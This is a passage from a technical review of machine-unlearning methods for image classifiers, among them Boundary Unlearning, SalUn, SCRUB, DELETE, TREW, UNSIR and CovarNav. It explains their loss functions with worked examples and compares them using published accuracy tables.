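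With random batches of 64 images, about 47% of CIFAR-100 batches and 99.9% of CIFAR-10 batches contain at least one image of a given class. Graves and colleagues subtracted the updates from only about 6% of batches to forget a CIFAR-100 class, which implies much smaller batches, images grouped by class or an incomplete removal. Accuracy on the forgotten class vanished immediately, while accuracy on the other classes dipped and recovered after brief training. In a separate test without this training, accuracy stayed near its original level only when they removed 1% of batches or fewer. They recommend random relabelling for larger removals. On MNIST, model inversion after the subtraction still vaguely showed the shape of the removed digit.

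Saving the updates also takes a lot of storage. One update to ResNet-18 takes about 44 megabytes at standard precision, so an epoch of 782 batches takes about 34 gigabytes. When Chen and colleagues tried the method on a smaller network, saving the updates doubled the training time to around 1,000 seconds, and unlearning took another 280 seconds.

### Boundary Unlearning

Chen and colleagues designed Boundary Shrink to imitate the way retrained networks sort forgotten images into similar classes. For each forgotten image $x$ with label $y$, it makes an altered copy:

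$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. Each pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. The original model then classifies the altered copy, and the class it predicts becomes the new label for the unaltered image.

For the cat photograph, the network might classify the altered copy as a dog. Training on the original photograph with the label "dog" then pushes the dog logit up by 0.89 and the cat logit down by 0.84, and hardly affects the others. The initial loss is 2.17, compared with 5.17 for the label "truck", so "dog" fits the network's existing predictions much better.

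Boundary Expanding avoids the search by adding an extra output to the network, such as an eleventh in a ten-class network. The network is trained to assign every forgotten image to this output, which is then deleted. Chen and colleagues argue that the deletion discards the information about the class. But the training rewards features that separate forgotten images from all the others, and deleting the output leaves those features unchanged. The method may therefore make the class easier to detect in the hidden layers.

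The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with a small convolutional network. They fine-tuned on the forget set alone for gradient ascent, random relabelling and both of their own methods.

| Network | Retain accuracy, test images | Forget accuracy, training images | Forget accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Retrained | 85.7% | 0% | 0% |
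| Retain-only fine-tuning | 86.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 80.4% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Random relabelling | 81.8% | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 81.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 83.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Boundary Expanding | 81.1% | 9.0% | 7.0% |

Retain-only fine-tuning has the best accuracy, but Chen and colleagues reject it because a membership attack could still identify the forgotten images as training data. Boundary Shrink ran 4.8 times as fast as retraining, and Boundary Expanding ran 29.7 times as fast. In a model that recognises ten celebrities, both methods reduced accuracy on test photographs of the removed person to below 1.5%. However, plots of the CIFAR-10 network showed that the forgotten images were less spread out after Boundary Shrink than after retraining.

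Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, argue that one large step in pixel space often fails to find a good boundary point. They instead take several steps of decreasing size and add random noise to the gradient before taking its sign. They prove that this search reaches a point where the gradient is small, though that point need not lie in another class. They can also add a loss on the retain set, so the operator can balance forgetting against accuracy.

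Another option replaces the single new label with a mixture based on the three largest logits. The published rule divides each of these logits by their sum and does not exclude the forgotten class. For the cat photograph, with logits of 5, 3 and 0, this rule gives a target of 62.5% cat. The code may use the altered copy's logits instead, but "cat" could still be among the top three.

Nahass and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets and on medical images, including photographs of the retina and brain scans, and report better forgetting and retention than earlier methods. They aim to maintain models rather than protect privacy. A hospital might want to remove the influence of images from an outdated scanner, which are a subgroup rather than a class. They also combine the feature layers of a network that forgot thoroughly with the final layer of one that stayed accurate.

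*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents AMUN, which fine-tunes the model on altered copies of the images to be forgotten, using the wrong labels the model already gives those copies. Because the model already predicts these labels, training changes the decision boundary mainly near the forgotten images and lowers the model's confidence on them. After AMUN removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, strong membership attacks did no better than guessing. The thesis uses a different method for whole classes.

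### SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, return to random labels but train only the weights that most affect the forget set. First they calculate the gradient of the forget loss, with the true labels, at the original weights $\theta_o$. A mask then selects the weights with large gradients:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_{D_f}/\partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma \text{ at } \theta_o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

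They usually set the threshold $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the weights have a mask of 1. If four weights have gradients of 0.02, −0.50, 0.30 and −0.01, the median size is 0.16 and the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0). Training then uses the randomly relabelled forget set together with the retain set, and multiplies each update by the mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the relabelled forget images plus $\alpha$ times the loss on the retain set. The first and fourth weights in the example never change.

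Unlike SSD, SalUn does not compare a weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the other classes. A filter that matters to both cats and dogs can pass the threshold, and only the retain loss protects it. The mask also doesn't change the false labels, so the cat photograph may still be labeled a truck.

In their main experiment with classifiers, Fan and colleagues removed random images. When they removed 10% of CIFAR-10, SalUn differed from retraining by an average of 1.15 percentage points over four measures, compared with 7.15 for random relabelling without a mask. They also removed ten classes, one at a time, from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On average, a separate classifier did not recognise the removed class in 99.8% of the images the generator then produced for its name.

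### What later tests changed

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retested these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table shows their accuracy results for removing a single class. The last column gives the share of automobile images that look like trucks, judged by the truck logit.

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Automobiles that look like trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8% | 0% | 90.1% |
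| Retain-only fine-tuning | 85.6% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 90.3% | 14.1% | 17.1% |
| Random relabelling | 84.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 87.7% | 0% | 21.5% |
| SalUn | 92.1% | 0% | 6.5% |

SalUn has the best retain accuracy of the five approximate methods, but its output is least like the retrained network's. Its random labels do not train the network to favour trucks. Boundary Unlearning's low score is more surprising, since Boundary Shrink is meant to move forgotten images into the nearest class. The score may be low because training moves these images only just across the boundary, where their truck logits are still lower than those of real trucks. Retain-only fine-tuning comes closest to the retrained network, perhaps because it gives the forgotten images no false labels, but it loses nine points of retain accuracy.

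Hatami and colleagues compared how much each method weakened the traces of forgotten classes inside a small network with how much it harmed those of retained classes. Existing methods, including gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn, showed little or no selectivity, and several relied partly on lowering the forgotten class's final-layer bias.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' tilted reweighting addresses the mismatch in outputs by shifting the renormalised target $\tilde p$ towards similar classes:

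$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\tilde p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j \neq f} \tilde p(j \mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}} \quad (y \neq f), \qquad q(f \mid x) = 0$$

The similarity $s_y$ is the cosine of the angle between the final-layer weight vectors of class $y$ and the forgotten class $f$, and $\beta$ is set to 10. Renormalising alone gives the cat photograph 72% for dog and 3.6% for each of the other eight classes. If the similarity were 0.3 for dog and zero for the others, the tilt would multiply dog's share by $e^3$, about 20, before rescaling, and dog would get 98%.

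Fine-tuning on these targets and the retain set gave 94.3% retain accuracy and 0% forget accuracy, and the network classified 83.6% of automobiles as trucks. Training only two randomly chosen layers took less compute and gave 94.4% retain accuracy and 0.3% forget accuracy, with outputs about as close to the retrained network's. Changing a small part of the network can therefore be enough to match the retrained network's outputs closely.

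## Training the model towards chosen outputs with a teacher

Relabelling trains the model towards a single label for each forget image, whereas tilted reweighting trains it towards a full set of probabilities. Researchers call the second kind of training knowledge distillation. In its original use, a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs. The teacher's outputs hold more information than labels do, and researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge". For example, if the teacher gives an automobile photograph 7% for truck and 2% for ship, the student also learns which classes look alike. In unlearning, the student usually starts as a copy of the original model, and the teacher's weights stay fixed.

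If the teacher gives class $k$ the probability $t_k$ and the student gives it $s_k$, each training step pushes the student's logit for that class in proportion to $t_k - s_k$. The push disappears once the two outputs match, so training has a definite stopping point, unlike gradient ascent.

The methods differ in what they train the student to output for forget images. The table uses the same automobile photograph as before. The original model gave it 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, 0.02 for ship and 0.01 for the other seven classes combined.

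| Method | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Other seven together | Training images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent teacher | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.70 | forget set, part of retain set |
| SCRUB | far from the original | not specified | not specified | not specified | forget and retain sets |
| DELETE | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | forget set |
| TREW, with a fourfold tilt towards truck | 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | forget and retain sets |

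### An untrained network as the teacher

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two teachers. The competent teacher $T_c$ is the original model, and the incompetent teacher $T_i$ is a network with random weights and no training. With $l = 1$ for a forget image and $l = 0$ for a retained one, the loss for the student $S$ is

$$L(x) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_c(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_i(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

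Training runs for one epoch on the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues report that this is about 70 times as fast as retraining.

An untrained network gives every class roughly the same probability, here about 0.10. For the automobile photograph, the truck logit gets a push of only 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, while the logits for frog, horse and the other unlikely classes each get a push of almost 0.10. Retraining instead makes truck by far the most likely answer.

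When Chundawat and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 78.5% and forget accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 78.3% and 0% for the retrained network. With another convolutional network, forget accuracy was 9.2%. The researchers attribute the remaining forget accuracy to the teacher's random guesses and argue that it protects privacy. But their retrained networks had 0% forget accuracy, so recognising a few forgotten images makes the student easier to distinguish from a retrained network.

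They also tested the method on parts of classes. They merged CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad ones and removed, for example, babies from "people". A retrained ResNet-18 still labelled 82% of baby images as people, because it had learned from boys, girls, men and women. The unlearned network labelled 77% of them as people. A student that fully matched the untrained teacher would average about 5%, so the retained images and the short training must have kept this student from matching it.

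The probabilities support this explanation. Chundawat and colleagues propose a Zero Retrain Forgetting score, which is 1 when a model's outputs on forget images match the untrained teacher's and falls as they diverge. They say the ideal score is whatever a retrained model would get, rather than 1. On baby images, the original network scored 0.84, the retrained one 0.87 and the unlearned one 0.98. The unlearned network mostly chose the right label, but its probabilities were spread much more evenly across the classes than the retrained network's.

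A single untrained network can also be biased towards an arbitrary class. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023), which deals with training spread over many devices, averages the outputs of several untrained networks and corrects the remaining bias. It uses these outputs instead of fixed artificial labels because labels chosen without regard to the network's structure are hard to learn, which slows unlearning and can leave it incomplete.

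A teacher trained briefly on the retained classes is more promising, since that training can lead it to classify an automobile as a truck. Chundawat and colleagues trained a teacher for one epoch on half of the retain set. When they removed rockets from a broad class of vehicles, the divergence between the student's outputs and the retrained network's fell from 0.04 to 0.02, but when they removed mushrooms from "vegetables", it rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The extra training also reduced the speedup over retraining from about 70 times to 20.

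*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher on a selected support set until the teacher reaches a chosen accuracy. A higher accuracy brought the teacher closer to the retrained model on forget images. But the student's results barely changed as the required accuracy rose from 30% to 99%, so a moderately trained teacher may be enough.

Training a model to copy an untrained teacher's outputs also doesn't guarantee that it forgets the class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning attack on networks unlearned this way raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0–18% to 70–98%.

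### Uniform targets without a teacher

Chundawat and colleagues also replaced the untrained network with a simple generator that gives all classes equal probabilities and adds random noise. When a ResNet-34 student was trained to forget rocket images, its accuracy on them was 5% with the generator as teacher, compared with 1% with an untrained ResNet-34 as teacher and 4% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the retained data was about 86% with either teacher. The untrained network therefore seems to offer little beyond a nearly uniform target.

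Forget-Aligned Model Reconstruction, the method in *Train Once, Forget Precisely*, trains directly towards uniform predictions on the forget set. To protect the other classes, it adds a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_o$:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta; D_f) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_o\|^2$$

The penalty limits how far the weights move, but not how much the predictions change. A small change to a filter used to recognize both dogs and cats can do more harm than a large change to a weight that hardly affects any output.

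Because uniform targets ignore the resemblance between automobiles and trucks, they are a poor estimate of what retraining would produce.

### SCRUB: moving away from the original

SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, uses the original model as its only teacher. The student stays close to it on retained images and moves away from it on forget images. Let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence from the original model's output to the student's on image $x$. SCRUB minimises

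$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \big(-\log p_y(x)\big) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x)$$

Here $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of retained and forget images, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weight the two retain terms. The middle term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Kurmanji and colleagues found that using only the last term also damaged the retained classes. Minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate, because the student had to match the teacher on some images and differ from it on others. SCRUB therefore alternates between an epoch on the forget set, which increases $d$, and an epoch on the retain set, which repairs the damage. It finishes with further epochs on the retain set.

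The experiment that removed a CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 used two forget epochs and three retain epochs. With about 4,000 forget images in batches of 512, the student took only about 16 steps away from the teacher. A short schedule is prudent because $d$, and therefore the forget term, can grow without bound, as in gradient ascent.

The start of training is also delicate because the student begins as a copy of the teacher, so $d$ and its gradient are both initially zero. Presumably the student's weights start to change because some layers, such as batch normalisation, behave differently during training than in normal use.

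SCRUB's forget term specifies what to avoid but not what to output instead, and it slightly favors lowering the probabilities of similar classes. Suppose two students both lower the automobile probability to 0.01. One gives 0.90 to truck, 0.05 to ship and 0.04 to the other seven classes combined, much as a retrained model might. The other gives 0.05 to truck, 0.04 to ship and 0.90 to the other seven combined. Their distances from the original output are 3.84 and 4.01, so the less plausible output scores better. This happens because the original model gave truck some probability, and a student can increase its distance by lowering that too.

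This may help explain a result from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues. After SCRUB removed automobiles from a CIFAR-10 network, the network classified 9.7% of automobile images as trucks, compared with 90.1% for a network retrained without automobiles.

SCRUB trains the student to have the highest possible error on the forget set, so Kurmanji and colleagues add a rewind step for privacy. The operator saves the student after every epoch and measures the final student's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. The operator then returns to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

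Suppose the operator is removing 100 cat photographs while keeping the others. If the final student mislabels 60% of the removed photographs but only 15% of held-out cat photographs, the operator goes back to an epoch where the error on the removed photographs was about 15%. If the forget set is the whole cat class, the final student should mislabel nearly all held-out cat photographs too, so there is no reason to go back.

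In Kurmanji and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, rewinding changed the result only once, when they removed 100 images of one class from ResNet-18. It lowered the accuracy of a simple membership attack from 78% to 59%. Guessing would be 50% accurate. Rewinding can't help when training stops before the student has forgotten enough, because no saved version has a higher error.

### DELETE: copying the original without the forgotten class

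Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, present DELETE, which uses the renormalised target. They start by splitting the divergence between any target $p$ and the student's output $q$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{b}\,\|\,q^{b}\big)}_{\text{forgetting loss}} + \underbrace{(1-p_f)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q\big)}_{\text{retention loss}}$$

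The pair $p^b = (p_f,\, 1-p_f)$ holds the forgotten class's probability and the total for the other classes. The distribution $\hat p$ holds the retained classes' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The student's $q^b$ and $\hat q$ are defined the same way. The forgetting loss therefore depends only on how much probability the forgotten class gets, and the retention loss depends only on how the rest is divided among the retained classes.

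The next table applies this formula to the automobile photograph at the start of training, when the student still gives the original output.

| Target | Forgetting loss | Retention loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Frog" alone | 2.30 | 4.25 |
| "Truck" alone | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Uniform over the nine retained classes | 2.30 | 1.33 |
| Tilted fourfold towards truck | 2.30 | 0.12 |
| Renormalised, as in DELETE | 2.30 | 0 |

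Every target here sets the automobile probability to zero, so the forgetting loss is the same. Only the renormalised target leaves the proportions among the retained classes unchanged. Zhou and colleagues criticise relabelling because a single false label such as "frog" does not preserve these proportions. They argue that this disturbs what the network knows about the retained classes.

DELETE computes the target by setting the original model's logit for the forgotten class to minus infinity and applying softmax. This is equivalent to masking the output, so a student that copied the target perfectly would give automobile photographs the same probabilities as a masked network. Unlike masking, training the student can change every layer.

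Zhou and colleagues froze the final layer to test whether DELETE could work by changing the features alone. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was still 0% and retain accuracy was 95.4%. With the same layer frozen, Boundary Expanding had 69.6% forget accuracy and 39.1% retain accuracy. DELETE can therefore change the features enough that the old final layer no longer predicts the forgotten class, though a new final layer might still detect it.

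DELETE needs only the forget set, its labels and a fixed copy of the original model. The table compares the test accuracy of DELETE and random relabelling, under the same restriction, after Zhou and colleagues removed one class. The face recogniser distinguished ten people from the VGGFace2 collection.

| Dataset | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, DELETE | Forget accuracy, DELETE | Retain accuracy, random labels | Forget accuracy, random labels |
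|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.03% | 0% | 82.18% | 1.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.64% | 76.57% | 0% | 66.99% | 1.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.42% | 62.15% | 0% | 58.84% | 2.00% |
| VGGFace2 | 98.89% | 97.67% | 0% | 97.22% | 0% |

When they removed 20 CIFAR-100 classes at once, retain accuracy was 79.3% and forget accuracy 1.2%, while retraining gave 80.4% and 0%.

DELETE's advantage mostly disappears when other methods can use retained images. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 94.98% for the incompetent teacher and 94.94% for SCRUB. On CIFAR-100 it was 77.63% and 77.41%, both slightly higher than DELETE's. Without retained images, the incompetent teacher's retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 87.13%, and its model still recognised 18.8% of forgotten test images. DELETE's main benefit is therefore that it works when the operator no longer has the retain set.

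Another experiment shows the risk of a flat target in that situation. Zhou and colleagues divided the original logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. For the automobile photograph, this would lower the truck target from 0.70 to 0.20 at $T = 5$ and to 0.14 at $T = 15$, close to the uniform 0.11. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% to 76.9% at $T = 5$ and to 18.8% at $T = 15$.

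Flatness may not be the only cause, since the incompetent teacher's nearly uniform target did much less damage without retained images. Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method but do not mention tuning it for each temperature.

They also applied DELETE to tasks beyond classifying ordinary photographs, including defence against backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them false labels, so that the pattern later triggers a wrong prediction. The defence first reconstructs the pattern and then unlearns its effect. For a 3 × 3 pixel pattern, DELETE reduced the attack's success rate from 98.8% to 1.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.8% to 83.5%. Using gradient ascent instead left the success rate at 8.0% and accuracy on clean images at 79.3%.

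In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area. After DELETE, this score was 0% for the forgotten class and 68.9% for the others, compared with 22.3% and 45.1% after random relabelling. Zhou and colleagues note that a segmentation network retrained without dogs may label dogs as cats or cows, and they show similar behaviour after DELETE.

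DELETE assumes that retraining would leave the proportions among the retained classes unchanged. Retrained networks favour the nearest class more strongly than DELETE assumes, and TREW is meant to correct the difference.

### TREW: tilting the target towards similar classes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call tilted reweighting TREW, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis uses TRW. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) cites what appears to be an earlier version of their paper, titled *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*.

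The tilting factor $e^{\beta s_y}$ grows with a class's similarity $s_y$ to the forgotten class. Suppose it is four times as large for truck as for the other classes. The values 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for ship and 0.10 for the other seven classes combined then become 2.80, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 3.10. Dividing by that total gives about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support this choice with two propositions. One is that, among all distributions over the retained classes with a given average similarity to the forgotten class, the tilted distribution is the closest to the original model's output in KL divergence.

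For example, let the similarity be 1 for truck and 0 for every other class, so that the average similarity is the probability of truck. Suppose a retrained model gives truck 0.90. Among distributions with the same average similarity, the one closest to the original output also gives truck 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 between ship and the others in the original ratio of two to one. The tilt is then about 3.9.

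Under the other proposition, some tilt brings the target closer to the retrained output if the retrained model favours similar classes more than the renormalised target does. Let $\beta_t$ be the strength at which the tilted target comes closest to the retrained output. Any positive strength up to $\beta_t$, and somewhat beyond it, gives a target at least as close as the renormalised one. An operator can't know $\beta_t$ without retraining, and even the best tilt may give an inaccurate target if the similarity scores are poor. Both propositions concern only the target, not the network that trains towards it or that network's features.

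To compute the similarity scores, TREW first reduces each final-layer weight vector to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. It then computes the cosines between the reduced vectors, multiplies them by 5 (the inverse temperature), and applies softmax so that the scores add up to one.

For automobile, the highest cosines were 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. These differences are small, so the tilt is weak. With the default $\beta = 10$, truck's share of the tilting factors is 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all nine classes had equal factors. If the other eight classes divide the rest equally, the target for truck rises only from 0.70 to about 0.77, far less than in the fourfold example.

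This weak tilt appears to have a surprisingly large effect. The table shows the results when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues varied $\beta$ while making a model forget the automobile class. Forget accuracy was 0% in every case.

| $\beta$ | Retain accuracy | Automobiles that look like trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (renormalised target) | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 82.1% |
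| 15 | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 77.7% | 98.6% |
| Retrained network | 94.6% | 90.1% |

The tilt seems to close most of the gap to retraining, but another test from the same study complicates this conclusion. Lowering the inverse temperature from 5 to 0.5 makes the similarity scores nearly equal, which should remove almost all of the tilt and give a result similar to the one for $\beta = 0$. Yet 81.4% of automobiles still looked like trucks. Either the outcome varies widely between runs or something other than the tilt contributes to the improvement.

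TREW gives every image of the forgotten class the same similarity scores. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tried separate scores for each image, based on how close its features were to the average features of each retained class. This lowered the share of automobiles classified as trucks from 82.1% to 65.6%, and accuracy on the retained classes from 94.3% to 93.4%. They suggest that shared scores work better because a retrained network treats the missing class largely as a group, classifying most automobiles as trucks despite differences between the photographs.

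## Forgetting a class when training images are missing

SCRUB and TREW train on images from both the forget set and the retain set, but an operator may no longer have those images. A person who asks a company to delete their photographs may expect it to delete them immediately, even if the company has more time to change the model. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) define the zero-glance setting, in which nobody may use the forget images after the request, even to unlearn them.

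The retain set can be unavailable too. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, give the examples of data that providers license for a limited time or charge for per use, and public datasets that later disappear. Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *CLUE*, design their method for phones and other small devices, which can't store the retain set or download it again.

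An operator may therefore have the model with only the forget images, with only some retained images, or with no images at all. Researchers name these settings inconsistently. Chundawat and colleagues use "zero-shot" for unlearning with no images, while *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) uses it for unlearning with the model and the forget images. *Jellyfish* (2026) groups both kinds of method under the heading "zero-shot", and the slides for *CLUE* call for "data-free" unlearning although the method trains on forget images.

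### UNSIR: noise in place of the forget images

Tarun and colleagues' method, UNSIR, needs some retained images but no forget images. It replaces them with noise made by the original model.

1. Start with an image $N$ of random pixels and keep the model's weights fixed. Adjust the pixels to minimise $-L(N, f) + \lambda\|N\|$, where $L(N, f)$ is the loss on $N$ when its label is the forgotten class $f$. This gives an image that scores very low for that class.
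2. Impair: train the model for one epoch on a mixture of noise, labelled as the forgotten class, and retained images with their true labels.
3. Repair: train for one more epoch on the retained images alone.

Suppose the forgotten class is cats and the model gives a noise image a 0.1% probability of being a cat. Training on that image with the label "cat" raises the cat logit by 0.999 times the learning rate, while the cat photograph from earlier, at 84%, would raise it by only 0.16 times the learning rate. The model quickly learns to associate the label with patterns that look nothing like a cat, and the mixture has no real cat photographs to preserve the old association. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, keeps the pixel values small. Without it, the model could learn to label any image with large pixel values "cat".

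On CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues optimised a batch of 256 noise images for 40 steps, copied it 20 times and added 1,000 photographs of each retained class. The learning rate was 0.02 for the impair step and 0.01 for the repair step. The process took under four seconds, compared with 617 seconds for retraining. ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 81.0% to 0%, but its accuracy on the retained classes also fell, from 77.9% to 71.1%. On CIFAR-100, with a pre-trained ResNet-18 and only 50 photographs per retained class, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 78.7% to 75.4%.

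Forgetting was harder with faces. When a ResNet-18 that recognised 100 people had to forget one of them, its accuracy on the other 99 people fell from 80.6% to 72.8%, and it still recognised 3% of the forgotten person's photographs. A vision transformer that had to forget 20 people still recognised 26% of their photographs.

One of the face experiments suggests that the impair step hides some of what it appears to remove. After two impair steps, forget accuracy was 0%. The repair step then raised it to 3%, although the repair data contained no photographs of the forgotten person. The rise is small, but the network can't have learned that face from other people's photographs. Two full cycles of impair and repair brought forget accuracy back to 0%, with 70.9% retain accuracy.

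*Synthetic Forgetting without Access* replaces the optimised noise with the output of a trained generator and works with only a small subset of the retained images.

### Unlearning with no images at all

Chundawat and colleagues' simpler zero-shot method also generates noise for the retained classes. For each one, it adjusts random pixels to minimise the loss, rather than maximise it as for the forgotten class, and uses the results in place of training images. The model then trains on both kinds of noise.

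Replacing the missing training images with noise mostly fails. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network called AllCNN, retain accuracy fell from 84.1% to 20.5%, and forget accuracy was still 5.1%. On MNIST, retain accuracy fell to 10.6%, about chance level. An image can have a very low loss for "dog" without resembling a dog, so training on it does little to preserve the features that recognise real dogs. A repair step with the same noise did not help.

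Their other method, gated knowledge transfer, builds a new network. The original model is the teacher $T$, and the student $S$ has the same architecture but starts from random weights. A generator turns random vectors into images, and training alternates between two goals:

- The generator changes to increase $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))$, so that it produces images on which teacher and student disagree.
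- The student changes to reduce the same divergence, along with a measure of how much its hidden activations differ from the teacher's.

A filter between the generator and the student blocks every image for which the teacher's probability of the forgotten class is $\epsilon$ or more. If the forgotten class is cats, the default $\epsilon = 0.01$ blocks an image that the teacher scores as 95% dog and 3% cat. A threshold of 0.1 was too loose. After about 1,750 epochs, every generated image exceeded it and the student stopped learning.

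The student starts from random weights, so unlike a copy of the original model, it has no cat features to remove. It can learn about cats only from images that pass the filter. With AllCNN on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 0% and retain accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 85.7% for a retrained network. But with a nine-layer ResNet, retain accuracy was only 56.8%, compared with 85.6% after retraining.

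The gap to retraining also depends on the class. With AllCNN, it was 0.1 points for deer but 10.5 for cats and 10.6 for dogs. Chundawat and colleagues attribute the differences to how entangled each class is with the others. The filter probably adds to the problem, because it removes dog images that look slightly like cats, and the student would learn the boundary of the dog class from those images.

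### CovarNav: rebuilding the retain set

Operators who still have the forget images can make more precise changes. *CovarNav* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2023) relabels each forget image with its highest-scoring wrong class, so the cat photograph is labeled "dog", and trains the model on the new labels. To protect the other classes, it uses model inversion to create substitutes for the retain set.

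Besides the score for the chosen class, the inversion uses two terms to keep the images plausible. One favours smooth images with moderate pixel values. The other favours images whose activations match the mean and variance that the batch normalisation layers stored for their inputs during training.

Abbasi and colleagues then restrict training so that it barely affects the stand-ins. If $x$ is a retained image's input to a layer with weights $W$, an update $\Delta W$ leaves the layer's output unchanged when

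$$\Delta W\,x = 0$$

Suppose the stand-ins' inputs all lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. If the training step for one unit's weights is (0.2, −0.1, 0.5), the method keeps only (0, 0, 0.5). In practice, inputs usually spread at least slightly in every direction, so protecting every direction would prevent any change to the weights. The method therefore protects only the main directions, which account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length.

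With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the protected directions with 900 stand-ins gave a retain accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 88.8% using all 45,000 real images. Relabelling alone, without any protection, also gave 89.0%, so this result is weak evidence for inversion. The face experiment, on ten people from VGGFace2, is more informative. Retain accuracy was 77.9% with relabelling alone, 81.0% with the stand-ins and 80.9% with real photographs. However, protection made forgetting less complete, with a forget accuracy of 3% instead of 0%.

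Other methods use different stand-ins for the missing images. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses adversarial samples and also confines the updates to a subspace. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) replaces retained examples with the final layer's weight vectors. In its experiments, adding random noise to those vectors lowered retain accuracy but left forget accuracy near zero, so forget accuracy alone can't be used to detect poor stand-ins.

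### Layer attack unlearning

Kim, Lee and Woo (2023), in *Layer Attack Unlearning*, use only the forget images and change only the final layer. Boundary Shrink's changes to the pixels require gradients through the whole network, so Kim and colleagues alter the features instead:

$$\phi \leftarrow \Pi\big(\phi + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\phi L(\phi, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps the altered features within a set distance. After several such steps, the final layer classifies the altered features as another class, say dog. A copy of that layer acts as the teacher, and its output on the altered features becomes the target for the unaltered features. The loss combines the label "dog" with a softer set of probabilities.

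These probabilities are very soft because Kim and colleagues apply softmax to the teacher's logits, divide the resulting probabilities by a temperature of 4, and apply softmax again. Even if the teacher is certain of "dog", the result is only 12.5% for dog and 9.7% for each of the other nine classes, including cat. Training can also stop as soon as the network mislabels a whole batch of forget images, the loosest of the targets described earlier.

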